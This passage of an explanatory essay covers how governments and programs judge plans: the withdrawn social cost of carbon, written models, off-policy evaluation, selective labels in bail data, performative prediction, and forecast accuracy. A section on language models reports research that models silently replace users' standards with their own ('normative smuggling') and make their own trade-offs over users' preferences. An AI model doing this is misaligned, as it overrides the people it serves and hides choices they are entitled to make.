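In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. In May his acting regulatory chief, Jeffrey Clark, wrote in a memo to agencies, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), that the government no longer keeps a uniform estimate and that agencies would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He told agencies to do the minimum the law requires where it makes them consider emissions, and to follow the 2003 circular for any estimates they still have to produce. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the memo ended the use of the Biden administration's value of $190 a ton.

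Clark argued that comparing highly uncertain dollar figures with more concrete costs would mislead the public. He listed eight uncertainties. One is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists regard as settled. Others are future economic growth, population and technology, and the last is which discount rates to use. If Stern is right about δ, the choice of discount rates doesn't belong on this list, because it depends on how much a person born in 2126 ought to count. Research can't settle that question, although better data would help with growth.

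The EPA has since applied similar reasoning to other pollution. Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules* reports that in January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its earlier figures had given the public a "false sense of precision". It planned to keep estimating emissions, and a spokesperson said that not monetising a health effect doesn't mean ignoring it. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, replied that the agency could give a range instead, as it had before. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that critics overstate the effect of the change, because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set its standards without comparing industry's costs with monetised health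 benefits.

In February 2026 the EPA also repealed its endangerment finding, the determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The agency estimates that ending the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles will save Americans money. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August 2026, predicts that it will cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

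Clark and the EPA are right that a figure such as $43 a ton looks more exact than it is. But their remedy leaves uncertain benefits out of the total, which has the same effect as valuing them at zero. It keeps the costs to industry, even though those are predictions too.

Officials who have no published figure still have to make the judgment. Suppose a rule costs $100 million, prevents two million tons of emissions and has no other benefits. An official who approves it because the benefits outweigh the costs values a ton at more than $50, and one who rejects it for the opposite reason values a ton at less. If officials don't write down their figures, nobody can check whether they used the same ones for earlier rules.

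### The case for written models

Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who pioneered computer simulations of companies and cities, defended computer models in his 1971 paper *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* by arguing that nobody makes decisions without a model. A mayor who has never used a computer has a mental model of her city, but it is vague and incomplete, and it can change during a single conversation. Forrester also thought that people often understand the separate parts of a system but misjudge what happens when the parts interact, which a computer can work out.

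His own work shows how a written model can help its critics. His simulation of a declining city implied that building low-cost housing would make the decline worse. Because he had published the equations, critics could object that the simulated city had no suburbs, whereas a similar omission in a mayor's hunch would have been much harder to identify.

The social cost of carbon is another example that supports Forrester's view. Because the models had stayed the same, GAO could show how much leaving out foreign harm changed the estimate. Someone who thinks that harm abroad should count, or that a 7% discount rate is too high, can rerun the calculation with other inputs, which they couldn't do if an expert had only given a conclusion that the rule was worth it.

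The defence also works for automated planners, at least for what their users have written. A councillor who reads "effect: the nurses get home" can ask how many nurses live near the route. Ghallab and colleagues add that when a model's assumptions are explicit, a system can check while carrying out the plan whether they still hold.

But you can't find an assumption in a written model if nobody thought to write it down. The planner's file won't contain a line that reads "taxi drivers are unaffected". Other assumptions are written down but still hard to see. In 2010 the working group chose the climate sensitivity, the economic scenarios and the discount rates, and left every other feature of the three models to their developers. An economist can examine those features, but most members of Congress can't.

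Publishing an assumption doesn't guarantee that people will describe it correctly, either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Didn't Use Best Available Science to Estimate the Costs of Climate Change* summarised GAO's report for the public and said that agencies had lowered the discount rates, when they had raised them. Anyone who opens GAO's report can still find the mistake.

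Being explicit can also make political agreement harder. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) cites an argument by Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller that machine learning forces policymakers to state their objectives. This exposes trade-offs that vague wording had let them avoid. All the councillors might support "a decent night service" until somebody has to tell a program whether to maximise the total number of riders or the number of nurses who ride. They might then disagree, and the town might get no bus. Being explicit still seems worthwhile for a public decision, since the trade-off exists whether or not anyone mentions it.

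### Language models

A councillor can now skip the modelling and ask a chatbot, "Would a night bus be a safe and affordable way to get people home in our town?" Suppose it replies that the bus would be both and would carry about 700 riders a night. The company that trained the chatbot's language model chose the training data and methods, but nobody there decided what "affordable" means for this town or how its residents compare with those of the other five towns. The councillor has no settings menu or table of inputs to check for the assumptions behind the answer.

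Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a word has several legitimate meanings and a language model settles on one, bypassing the discussion that people would normally have about it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT which ones did. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show that the Bible is a borderline case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *normative smuggling* when a model replaces the user's standards with its own and the result looks neutral. A manager who asks which applicant is the most "qualified" may get a name without learning whether the model favoured productivity or leadership.

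They collect findings from several other groups:

- Arunasalam and colleagues found that in everyday subjective choices, models made their own trade-offs instead of following people's preferences.
- Two groups found that different models work with different definitions of "hate speech".
- He and colleagues had a panel of models apply the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity.
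- Wang and colleagues found that models asked for "unbiased" answers tended to ignore differences between groups, although some ideas of fairness require people to take those differences into account.

None of these findings is about evaluating a plan, and the paper that collects them is mostly conceptual, so it doesn't show how often the problem would affect a council. But "safe" and "affordable" are the same sort of word as "qualified", so models probably don't handle them very differently.

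Human advisers also decide what ambiguous words mean without telling anyone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that many people consult the same few models, that users tend to take the answer as final, and that institutions usually have named authors and ways to appeal. The first point is the hardest to dismiss, because one consultant's odd idea of what is affordable affects her clients, but the same oddity in a popular model could affect hundreds of towns.

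The councillor could usefully ask the chatbot to list its assumptions, because reading the list may remind her that "affordable" could mean no subsidy or a subsidy the town can manage. But the list is also generated text, and she can't confirm that those assumptions produced the 700.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, calls the missing ability *tracing*, which means following, by the standards of one's field, how a result came about. He discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who worried that machine-learning systems build internal representations that people can't interpret. For instance, a system might sort scans into cancer and non-cancer using marks on the image that are unrelated to the disease. Ratti considers Humphreys too pessimistic, because scientists still control other important parts of these systems. That is reassuring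 for a research team that builds its own system, but less so for a council that uses a commercial chatbot, since it controls very little besides the question it asks.

The councillor can settle the meaning of a word by changing the question, for example by adding that "affordable" means no subsidy. When analysts reran the carbon models, they could change one input and hold the rest fixed. But a reworded question may change other parts of the answer too, and even the same question can get a different answer the next day. If the forecast falls from 700 to 500, she can't tell how much of the drop is due to the no-subsidy condition.

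Forrester's defence therefore covers a written model that a chatbot produces on request, but not the chatbot's direct answer. The councillor could ask for a spreadsheet, which might multiply the 2,000 people out late by 50%, the share who live near the route, and by 70%, the share of those who would take the bus, to get 700 riders. The staff may never learn why the chatbot used 70%, but they can survey residents, and if the survey gives 60%, they can enter that instead and get 600.

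## Can a program judge an untried option from records of past decisions?

The council will vote on its night bus only once, but public bodies make many smaller decisions repeatedly and record the results. Suppose the town's transport office helps late-shift workers who have no way home. It lends most of them a bicycle and gives a few a taxi voucher, and it counts a case as a success if the worker still has the job six months later. A councillor proposes giving everyone a voucher. Nobody has tried that rule, but some workers have had vouchers, so a program may be able to estimate the rule's success rate from the office's files. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. A "policy" is a rule for choosing an action in each case, and the evaluation is "off-policy" because the records come from a different rule.

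### Reweighting the records

Suppose the office chose by lot and gave each worker a 10% chance of a voucher. Of 1,000 workers, 100 received vouchers, and 60 of those kept their jobs. Since one worker in ten got a voucher, each of them stands in for ten workers. The estimated success rate for "always give a voucher" is

60 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.6.

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) sets out the general method. With n cases, the estimate is

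(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub> × π(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) / μ(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>).

Here x<sub>i</sub> is what the office knew about worker i, a<sub>i</sub> is what it gave that worker, and r<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. μ is the old rule's probability of taking that action, and π is the new rule's. The fraction π/μ is the *importance weight*. Under "always give a voucher", π is 1 for vouchers and 0 for bicycles, so each voucher case has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each bicycle case has a weight of 0.

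So far the formula has only reproduced the 60% success rate among voucher holders. It is more useful when the old rule favoured some people. Suppose instead that half the workers were nurses, who had an 80% chance of a voucher, and half were bar staff, who had a 20% chance. Of 400 nurses with vouchers, 320 kept their jobs, and of 100 bar staff with vouchers, 40 did. The raw success rate is 360 out of 500, or 72%, which is too high because most of the voucher holders were nurses. The weighted estimate is

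(320/0.8 + 40/0.2) / 1,000 = 0.6.

How far off might such an estimate be? If everyone has the same chance μ of a voucher and the true success rate is p, the standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is

√((p/μ − p²) / n).

For p = 0.6, μ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.075. If the office had given vouchers to only 1% of workers, it would be about 0.24, because only about ten workers would hold vouchers. Each would stand in for 100 workers, so one more success would raise the estimate by 0.1.

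The number of cases therefore matters less than the *overlap* between the rules, meaning how often the old rule did what the new one would do. Weighting gives the right answer on average when the old probabilities are known, but *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) notes that the estimates can vary widely when the rules overlap little. If the office never gave anyone a voucher, its files contain no evidence about vouchers, and any estimate has to come from a model. The council has the same problem with the night bus, which has never run in the town.

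Overlap shrinks quickly when a rule covers a series of decisions. If the office decides again every month and tosses a coin each time, only one worker in 1,024 will get vouchers for ten months in a row. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) uses a method that compares how often each situation arises under the two rules, instead of multiplying the weights for every past decision. This helps if workers reach the same situation by different routes, but not if the new rule would lead to situations that rarely arose under the old one.

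The method also needs the right probabilities. A lottery provides them, but most offices don't use one. If clerks gave vouchers to workers who seemed determined to keep their jobs, and didn't record that judgment, the program would count the effect of the workers' determination as an effect of the vouchers.

### Adding a model

In the *direct method*, a program instead learns a model that predicts each worker's chance of success with each option, then averages the predictions for the options the new rule would choose. This method can produce an estimate even without overlap, but it assumes the model is right about workers unlike any who have had a voucher.

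The *doubly robust* method uses the model's predictions and then corrects them with the weighted records. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of workers would succeed with a voucher. Among the 100 who had one, it predicted 70 successes and there were 60. Since each of them stands in for ten workers, the model predicts about 100 successes too many in 1,000 cases, and the corrected estimate is

0.7 + 10 × (60 − 70) / 1,000 = 0.6.

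The standard error falls from 0.075 to 0.05 because the program now applies the large weights only to the model's mistakes, so even a rough model can help.

The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the model is accurate, as *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) explains. Suppose the office believes it gave vouchers to 10% of workers but actually gave them to 20%, so there were 200 vouchers and 120 successes. Weighting alone gives 120 × 10 / 1,000, an impossible success rate of 120%. With a model that correctly predicts 60%, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 60%. With the model that predicts 70%, both the probabilities and the model are wrong, and the estimate is 50%.

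*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also warns against testing a rule on the records it came from. If the staff try a hundred rules on one set of files and keep the best, some of its success on those files will be luck.

### Selective labels

Some records lack outcomes for the people a new rule would treat differently. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A program could help by predicting who would fail to return to court, but the records show this only for defendants who were released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a program learns to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the released defendants aren't a random sample, because judges chose whom to release.

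Suppose judges see 100 young defendants and jail 20 who have gang tattoos, which the files don't mention. Of the 80 they release, 8 miss court. A program that uses only age to predict risk from these outcomes will estimate a 10% risk for all 100. If 12 of the 20 with tattoos would also have missed court, releasing everyone would lead to 20 missed appearances, twice as many as the program predicts.

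If judges never release people with a certain kind of tattoo, the records can't show how those people would behave after release, and reweighting the records can't fix this. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the usual corrections assume that every case had some chance of having its outcome recorded, which is doubtful when experts agree about whom to exclude.

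The standard test of a program doesn't reveal the problem either. Developers set aside some cases during training and check the program's predictions against them. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), such a test shows how a program will do on new cases only if the test cases are independent of the program, come from the same population as the new cases and are numerous enough. Test cases drawn only from released defendants don't come from the same population if the program will also assess people whom judges would have jailed.

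### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to work around the missing outcomes. It used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers trained a program to predict that risk. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

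This might only mean that the judges disliked jailing people. To test that explanation, the researchers relied on the fact that chance largely determined which judge heard a case. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer missed appearances. The researchers then took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing the riskiest until the release rate matched that of the stricter judges. Missed appearances would have fallen by 20.1%. This comparison doesn't require anyone to guess what jailed defendants would have done, because everyone jailed in the simulation had actually been released, so the records show whether they missed court.

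A program that made every decision would also release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the program could reduce missed court appearances by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more missed appearances. They then tried a much harsher assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The gains fell to about 14% and 19%, so they didn't depend entirely on the first assumption.

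The study also shows why a program's accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to use it: the benefit depends on how well judges already decide. The program scored 0.707 on a common accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a program with a much higher score couldn't improve the decisions of judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, but a much worse one could help if judges released people at random.

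A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk or may care about something else. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) took a more cautious approach to the same records and asked whether accurate predictions, any private information and a limited set of preferences could together explain each judge's decisions. The preferences could depend on, for example, the defendant's race and age. At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges made decisions that no such combination could explain, and these judges reacted too little to differences in risk.

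That is weaker than the earlier finding that the program beat each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, but it is easier to defend. It still depends on an assumption about what judges value. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that if judges may care about anything in the file, any pattern of decisions is compatible with the judges making accurate predictions.

Other criticisms concern what would happen if a court used such a program. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that judges would always follow it, and said that only a trial of the program could show its real effect. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a program's recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, apparently because it protected judges from blame if something went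 wrong. A program's effect therefore depends on how it presents its prediction as well as on the prediction.

Release may also depend on more than the judge's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then pays or stays in jail. A record of release may therefore reflect the defendant's savings as much as the judge's view of the risk.

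New York changed its bail rules in 2019, so the results may not apply to its courts today. Researchers still lack a general way to fill in the missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every available method depends on unverifiable assumptions, much as narrowing Manski's bounds for the silent towns required assumptions about them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

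Off-policy evaluation usually assumes that people will respond to each option as they did before, but a published forecast can change what people do. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made accurate economic forecasting impossible, because an authoritative forecast would cause activity that changed the result. *Performative Prediction* (2023), which recounts his argument, gives the example of a forecast traffic jam that may not happen because drivers hear about it and avoid the road.

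Some economists replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose the council runs more buses when the forecast is higher, and the extra buses attract riders, so that a forecast of f leads to 300 + 0.5f riders. A forecast of 700 leads to 650 riders. If the staff change the forecast to 650, 625 people ride, and if they keep updating it, it approaches 600, the forecast that matches the ridership it leads to. But updating doesn't always work. If ridership were 2f − 600, a forecast of 600 would still be correct, but a forecast of 700 would lead to 800 riders, and updating the forecast to 800 would lead to 1,000.

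The reply also requires the outcome to change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose people avoid crowded buses, so 400 ride if the forecast is 650 or more and 900 ride otherwise. Then no forecast can come true.

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. Developers ordinarily choose a model θ that has the smallest average loss on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model, and write D(θ) for the cases that arise once people use it. The average loss is then the *performative risk*,

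PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(z; θ)],

where z is a case, ℓ is the loss and E is the average. Changing the model now changes both the predictions and the cases. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that the prediction itself does the disturbing.

Later work has weakened Morgenstern's conclusion but hasn't removed the reason for his worry. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them, but adds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. "Accurate" here means roughly that certain statistical tests can't distinguish the predictions from the outcomes. In the crowded-bus example, a forecaster who switched at random between 649 and 650 would be right on average, since half the nights would have 400 riders and half 900, but the forecasts wouldn't help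 anyone decide how many buses to send.

An accurate prediction can also do harm. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, and the borrower may default because of it. The bank's records will show a correct prediction, although the borrower might have repaid at a lower rate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the related idea of *performative power*, a firm's ability to steer people through its predictions, possibly towards whatever is most profitable.

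A forecast can also affect which outcomes people observe. If the council runs the night bus only when the program forecasts at least 650 riders, a forecast of 500 will end the plan, and nobody will learn whether 800 people would have come. Over many such decisions, the council could learn from its records which buses it ran because a forecast was too high, but not which ones it rejected because a forecast was too low.

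### The case against predicting individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that these problems are serious enough to count against a whole class of programs. They use *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. A forecast of bus ridership is outside the definition, but a program that decided which workers get taxi vouchers would be inside it. From 387 articles, reports and web pages they chose eight systems, for purposes such as bail, hiring, lending and child protection, and they raise seven objections:

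- **Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.** A student may be likely to leave college because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring won't keep her there.
- **Developers often predict a substitute for what matters.** One health program predicted patients' costs in place of their medical needs, but people with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest.
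- **The training data come from elsewhere.** In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people.
- **People's futures are hard to predict,** with or without machine learning.
- **Errors fall unevenly on different groups.** If two groups reoffend at different rates, a program whose risk scores are equally reliable for both can't also have equal rates of false alarms.
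- **A proper appeals process uses up the savings.** A Dutch welfare program wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud, and many couldn't correct the data behind the decision.
- **People respond to the rule.** Under a proposal to give kidneys to the patients with the most years to gain, some patients would have had less reason to look after their own kidneys.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems fail at their own aims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that developers should have to show otherwise before anyone uses them. They checked each of the seven objections against each of the eight systems, and had only partial or circumstantial evidence for 34 of the 56 combinations. They attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. That secrecy is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't establish that every system has every flaw.

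Defenders reply that some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and other researchers had earlier given the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, who needs to know whether it will rain, not what umbrellas do to the weather. They thought bail was similar, because jailing a defendant is known to prevent flight. Wang and colleagues say they found no real case as simple as the umbrella. Higher bail may make people more likely to reoffend, for instance, and a court could help defendants turn up instead of jailing them. Kleinberg's group seems right about the narrow choice between jail and release when the only aim is to prevent missed appearances, but a prediction of who will miss court doesn't show whether jail is the best way to prevent it.

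A second defence is that statistical rules have usually predicted better than experts. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) argues that the comparison favours rules from the start, because a rule is bound to win when predictions are judged by their average score. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and 30 of them would miss court. If both kinds of error count equally, the best prediction from the file is that each will appear, which is wrong 30 times. Nobody working from the same file can do better on average. The argument supports using statistics wherever the average is what matters, but whether a court should consider only the average is a value judgment.

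Some researchers are instead trying to reduce the gap between prediction and decision. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) observes that people commonly choose the most accurate prediction method first and then decide what level of risk should trigger action. It analyses the two choices together and judges them by *regret*, the difference between the result of a decision and the best result available. This addresses the first of the seven objections, although someone must still say how good or bad each result is.

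Wang and colleagues also accept that their objections matter less when the stakes are low, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Human judgment is inconsistent and often biased, and ordinary bureaucratic rules are crude and rarely tested. One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has a chance. A lottery with known odds would also give the transport office the records that off-policy evaluation needs. Wang and colleagues doubt that a lottery would suit bail decisions, because two people with the same file have a strong claim to the same treatment.

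## How accurate have predictions about plans been?

Suppose the council's staff forecast 650 riders a night. Before relying on that figure, the council could check how far off similar forecasts have been. Researchers have compared many forecasts with what happened, mostly for plans that were carried out.

### Railways and roads

In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005) studied 210 transport projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998 at a total cost of about $59 billion. For each project, they compared the traffic forecast that decision-makers had when they approved it with the actual traffic in the first year of operation.

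The researchers treated two German lines among the 27 railways as outliers. The other 25 railways carried on average 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, so the forecasts were roughly double the actual numbers. More than nine in ten of those forecasts were too high, and none of the 25 carried over 20% more passengers than forecast. With the two German lines included, the average shortfall was 39.5%.

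On the 183 road projects, by contrast, traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast, and large overestimates were about as common as large underestimates. But half the forecasts were wrong by more than 20% in either direction. If a forecast of 650 bus riders were as inaccurate as the average railway forecast, 316 people would ride. If it were as inaccurate as the road forecasts, there would be an even chance that between 520 and 780 people would ride.

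Forecasts didn't improve over the 30 years. A preliminary US government study of 19 newer railways found that 68% carried fewer than four-fifths of the passengers forecast, compared with 84% in the larger sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference was a real improvement.

Cost forecasts tend to be wrong as well. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, which draws on the same research programme, gives average cost overruns of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads. Cost overruns compound the effect of errors in passenger forecasts. Suppose planners expect a railway to bring $1.50 of benefits for every dollar it costs, but it gets 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast and costs 44.7% more. If benefits are proportional to passenger numbers, it brings about 50 cents of benefits per dollar.

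### Honest mistakes, selection and deception

A council that wants to correct for forecasting errors needs to know why forecasters went wrong, which an average error doesn't show. Better data might help with an honest mistake, but they won't help much if the forecaster wants the plan approved.

The road forecasters seem to have been mostly honest, since their forecasts were wrong in both directions. In Denmark, traffic fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the fall would last. When traffic grew again, their average error rose from 3% to 55% within about a decade.

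Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the railway forecasts were too consistently high to be honest mistakes. They also looked at how project managers and researchers had explained errors in 234 projects. For railways, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation, while for roads the main ones were technical. Railways usually compete harder for funds, which gives their promoters more reason to exaggerate.

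This is good evidence that some forecasters lied, but it doesn't show how much of the error was due to lying. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that people's explanations of their actions may differ from what they did. Honest people can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. In private estimates that weren't meant to win a contract, the members predicted that they would need another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years.

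Selection can also make honest forecasts too high. Suppose two bus routes would each carry 600 riders, and the forecast for each is equally likely to be 100 too high or 100 too low. The council picks the route with the higher forecast. Three times in four, at least one forecast is 700, and the council picks that route. The forecast for the chosen route therefore averages

3/4 × 700 + 1/4 × 500 = 650,

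which is 50 too high, although neither forecast was biased. With ten routes to choose from, the chosen forecast would almost always be 700.

Economists call this the *winner's curse*. In the discussion paper *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) describe how it can affect the cost of public works. If planners assemble a project from the components that look cheapest, they will tend to pick ones with underestimated costs. The effect grows with uncertainty, and probably also with the number of projects competing for the same money, so the difference between railways and roads is consistent with selection as well as with deception.

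An honest mistake can also turn into a deception. French engineers underestimated the cost of a canal through Panama in the 1880s because they relied on their experience at Suez. When the real size of the job became clear, the company's leaders refused to revise the figures because they feared the share price would collapse.

### The cost of regulations

Governments tend to underestimate the cost of their own projects but often overestimate what their regulations will cost other people. In the published version of their study, Harrington and colleagues compared official estimates for 28 regulations with later assessments. The estimates of total cost were too high for 14 regulations and too low for 3. The earlier discussion paper, which covered 25 regulations, counted 12 overestimates and 6 underestimates, so the exact balance is somewhat uncertain.

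Regulators' estimates of the cost per unit were often about right, at least for rules on pollution and workplace safety. The wrong ones were too high about as often as too low. Estimates of the total cost were too high largely because the rules did less than regulators expected. Suppose an agency expects a rule to prevent a million tons of emissions at $100 a ton, for a total of $100 million. If some firms don't comply and the rule prevents only 600,000 tons at the same price, it costs $60 million. The agency has overestimated the total cost, and probably the benefits too.

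Rules that rely on economic incentives, such as permits that firms can trade, are an exception. Regulators consistently overestimated their cost per unit, and unexpected inventions seem to have been an important reason.

Some of the estimates were high because several environmental laws encourage agencies to estimate the most a rule could cost. This resembles choosing 820 riders from the five towns' record because underestimates are worse. A reader who takes such a figure for a best guess will be misled, even though the agency followed the law. Industry also has a reason to complain when an official estimate is too low and little reason when it is too high, so agencies hear more about underestimates.

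Fewer studies have checked predicted benefits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises reviews by Resources for the Future, which found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25%. Their estimates were about right for six and too low for six. Follow-up studies are also often incomplete. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 major rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. Most of these studies covered how firms had complied, but only some gave information about the cost per unit.

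### Early sites and published trials

A forecast can also be wrong even when it is based on excellent evidence. The American company Opower works with electricity suppliers to send households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) had results from 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households. He used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101, correcting for measured differences between the households.

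The press had reported that the letters consistently cut electricity use by about 2%. Allcott's predictions for the later sites were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Nationwide, an error of that size would amount to $560 million to $920 million worth of electricity.

This error arose from honest, sensible decisions. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers also responded more. Suppliers usually began with the households that used the most electricity, which could save the most. The early results were therefore a poor guide to later ones. Correcting for the households' recorded characteristics, as in the formula for applying a trial's result to a new town, didn't remove the error. Still, Allcott found that trials from other sites were a better guide than non-experimental estimates from the same site.

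Allcott describes a similar problem in medicine. Two large trials of an operation on the artery in the neck accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Later records showed that the death rate was significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have been better off with drugs.

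Publication can also be selective. DellaVigna and Linos studied "nudges" in *RCTs to Scale* (2022). Nudges are small changes, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, meant to influence people without forbidding anything or paying them. In 26 published trials covering 74 nudges, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Two units that advise American governments also gave the researchers their complete records. In the 126 trials that qualified, covering 243 nudges and 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

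The published trials were much smaller. A typical one could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, according to DellaVigna and Linos, and its result would have to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 1.4 points and researchers wrote up only significant results, every favourable published result would be at least three times the true effect. The final version of the study attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government units sent letters and emails. A draft two years earlier had found that selective publication could explain the whole gap.

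The median forecast of what the government units would achieve was 4 points, almost three times the true average. Practitioners who worked on nudges did much better, with a median of 1.95. The other forecasters may have relied on published trials without allowing for unpublished ones with disappointing results.

People seem to be too optimistic about experiments more generally. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than others, but experts on a subject did no better than academics from outside it. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so confidence would be a poor basis for the council's choice of forecaster.

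### Programs against people

In the Fragile Families Challenge, an early prediction contest in sociology, researchers built models to forecast how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did poorly, which led some to ask whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that low scores alone can't prove they are, because the data may have covered too few families or left out something important.

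Newer contests ask about public events, and programs have quickly improved at predicting them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for *bots*, which are programs that research a question, usually using language models, and submit a forecast. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with the best bots' combined forecast. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so neither side was clearly better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

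The bots did relatively well on questions with a numerical answer, the kind the council is asking. But there were only 21 of those, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the results. Nine of the ten professionals also got a higher total score than any single bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a similar test called ForecastBench. It compares programs with *superforecasters*, people who have done exceptionally well at forecasting. Some of its questions come from prediction websites, and others are about how a data series, such as a share price, will change. By July 2026, the best programs were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. On the questions from prediction websites, a system by the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

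The institute calls this likely parity and not victory. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it must estimate how they would have done on the newer questions, and that estimate gets less reliable every year. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that a few top human forecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

### Predicting the results of experiments

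Forecasters in a tournament predict what will happen, while the council needs to know what its plan would change. Researchers can test predictions about a change by running an experiment, in which they carry out both options on different people and measure the difference.

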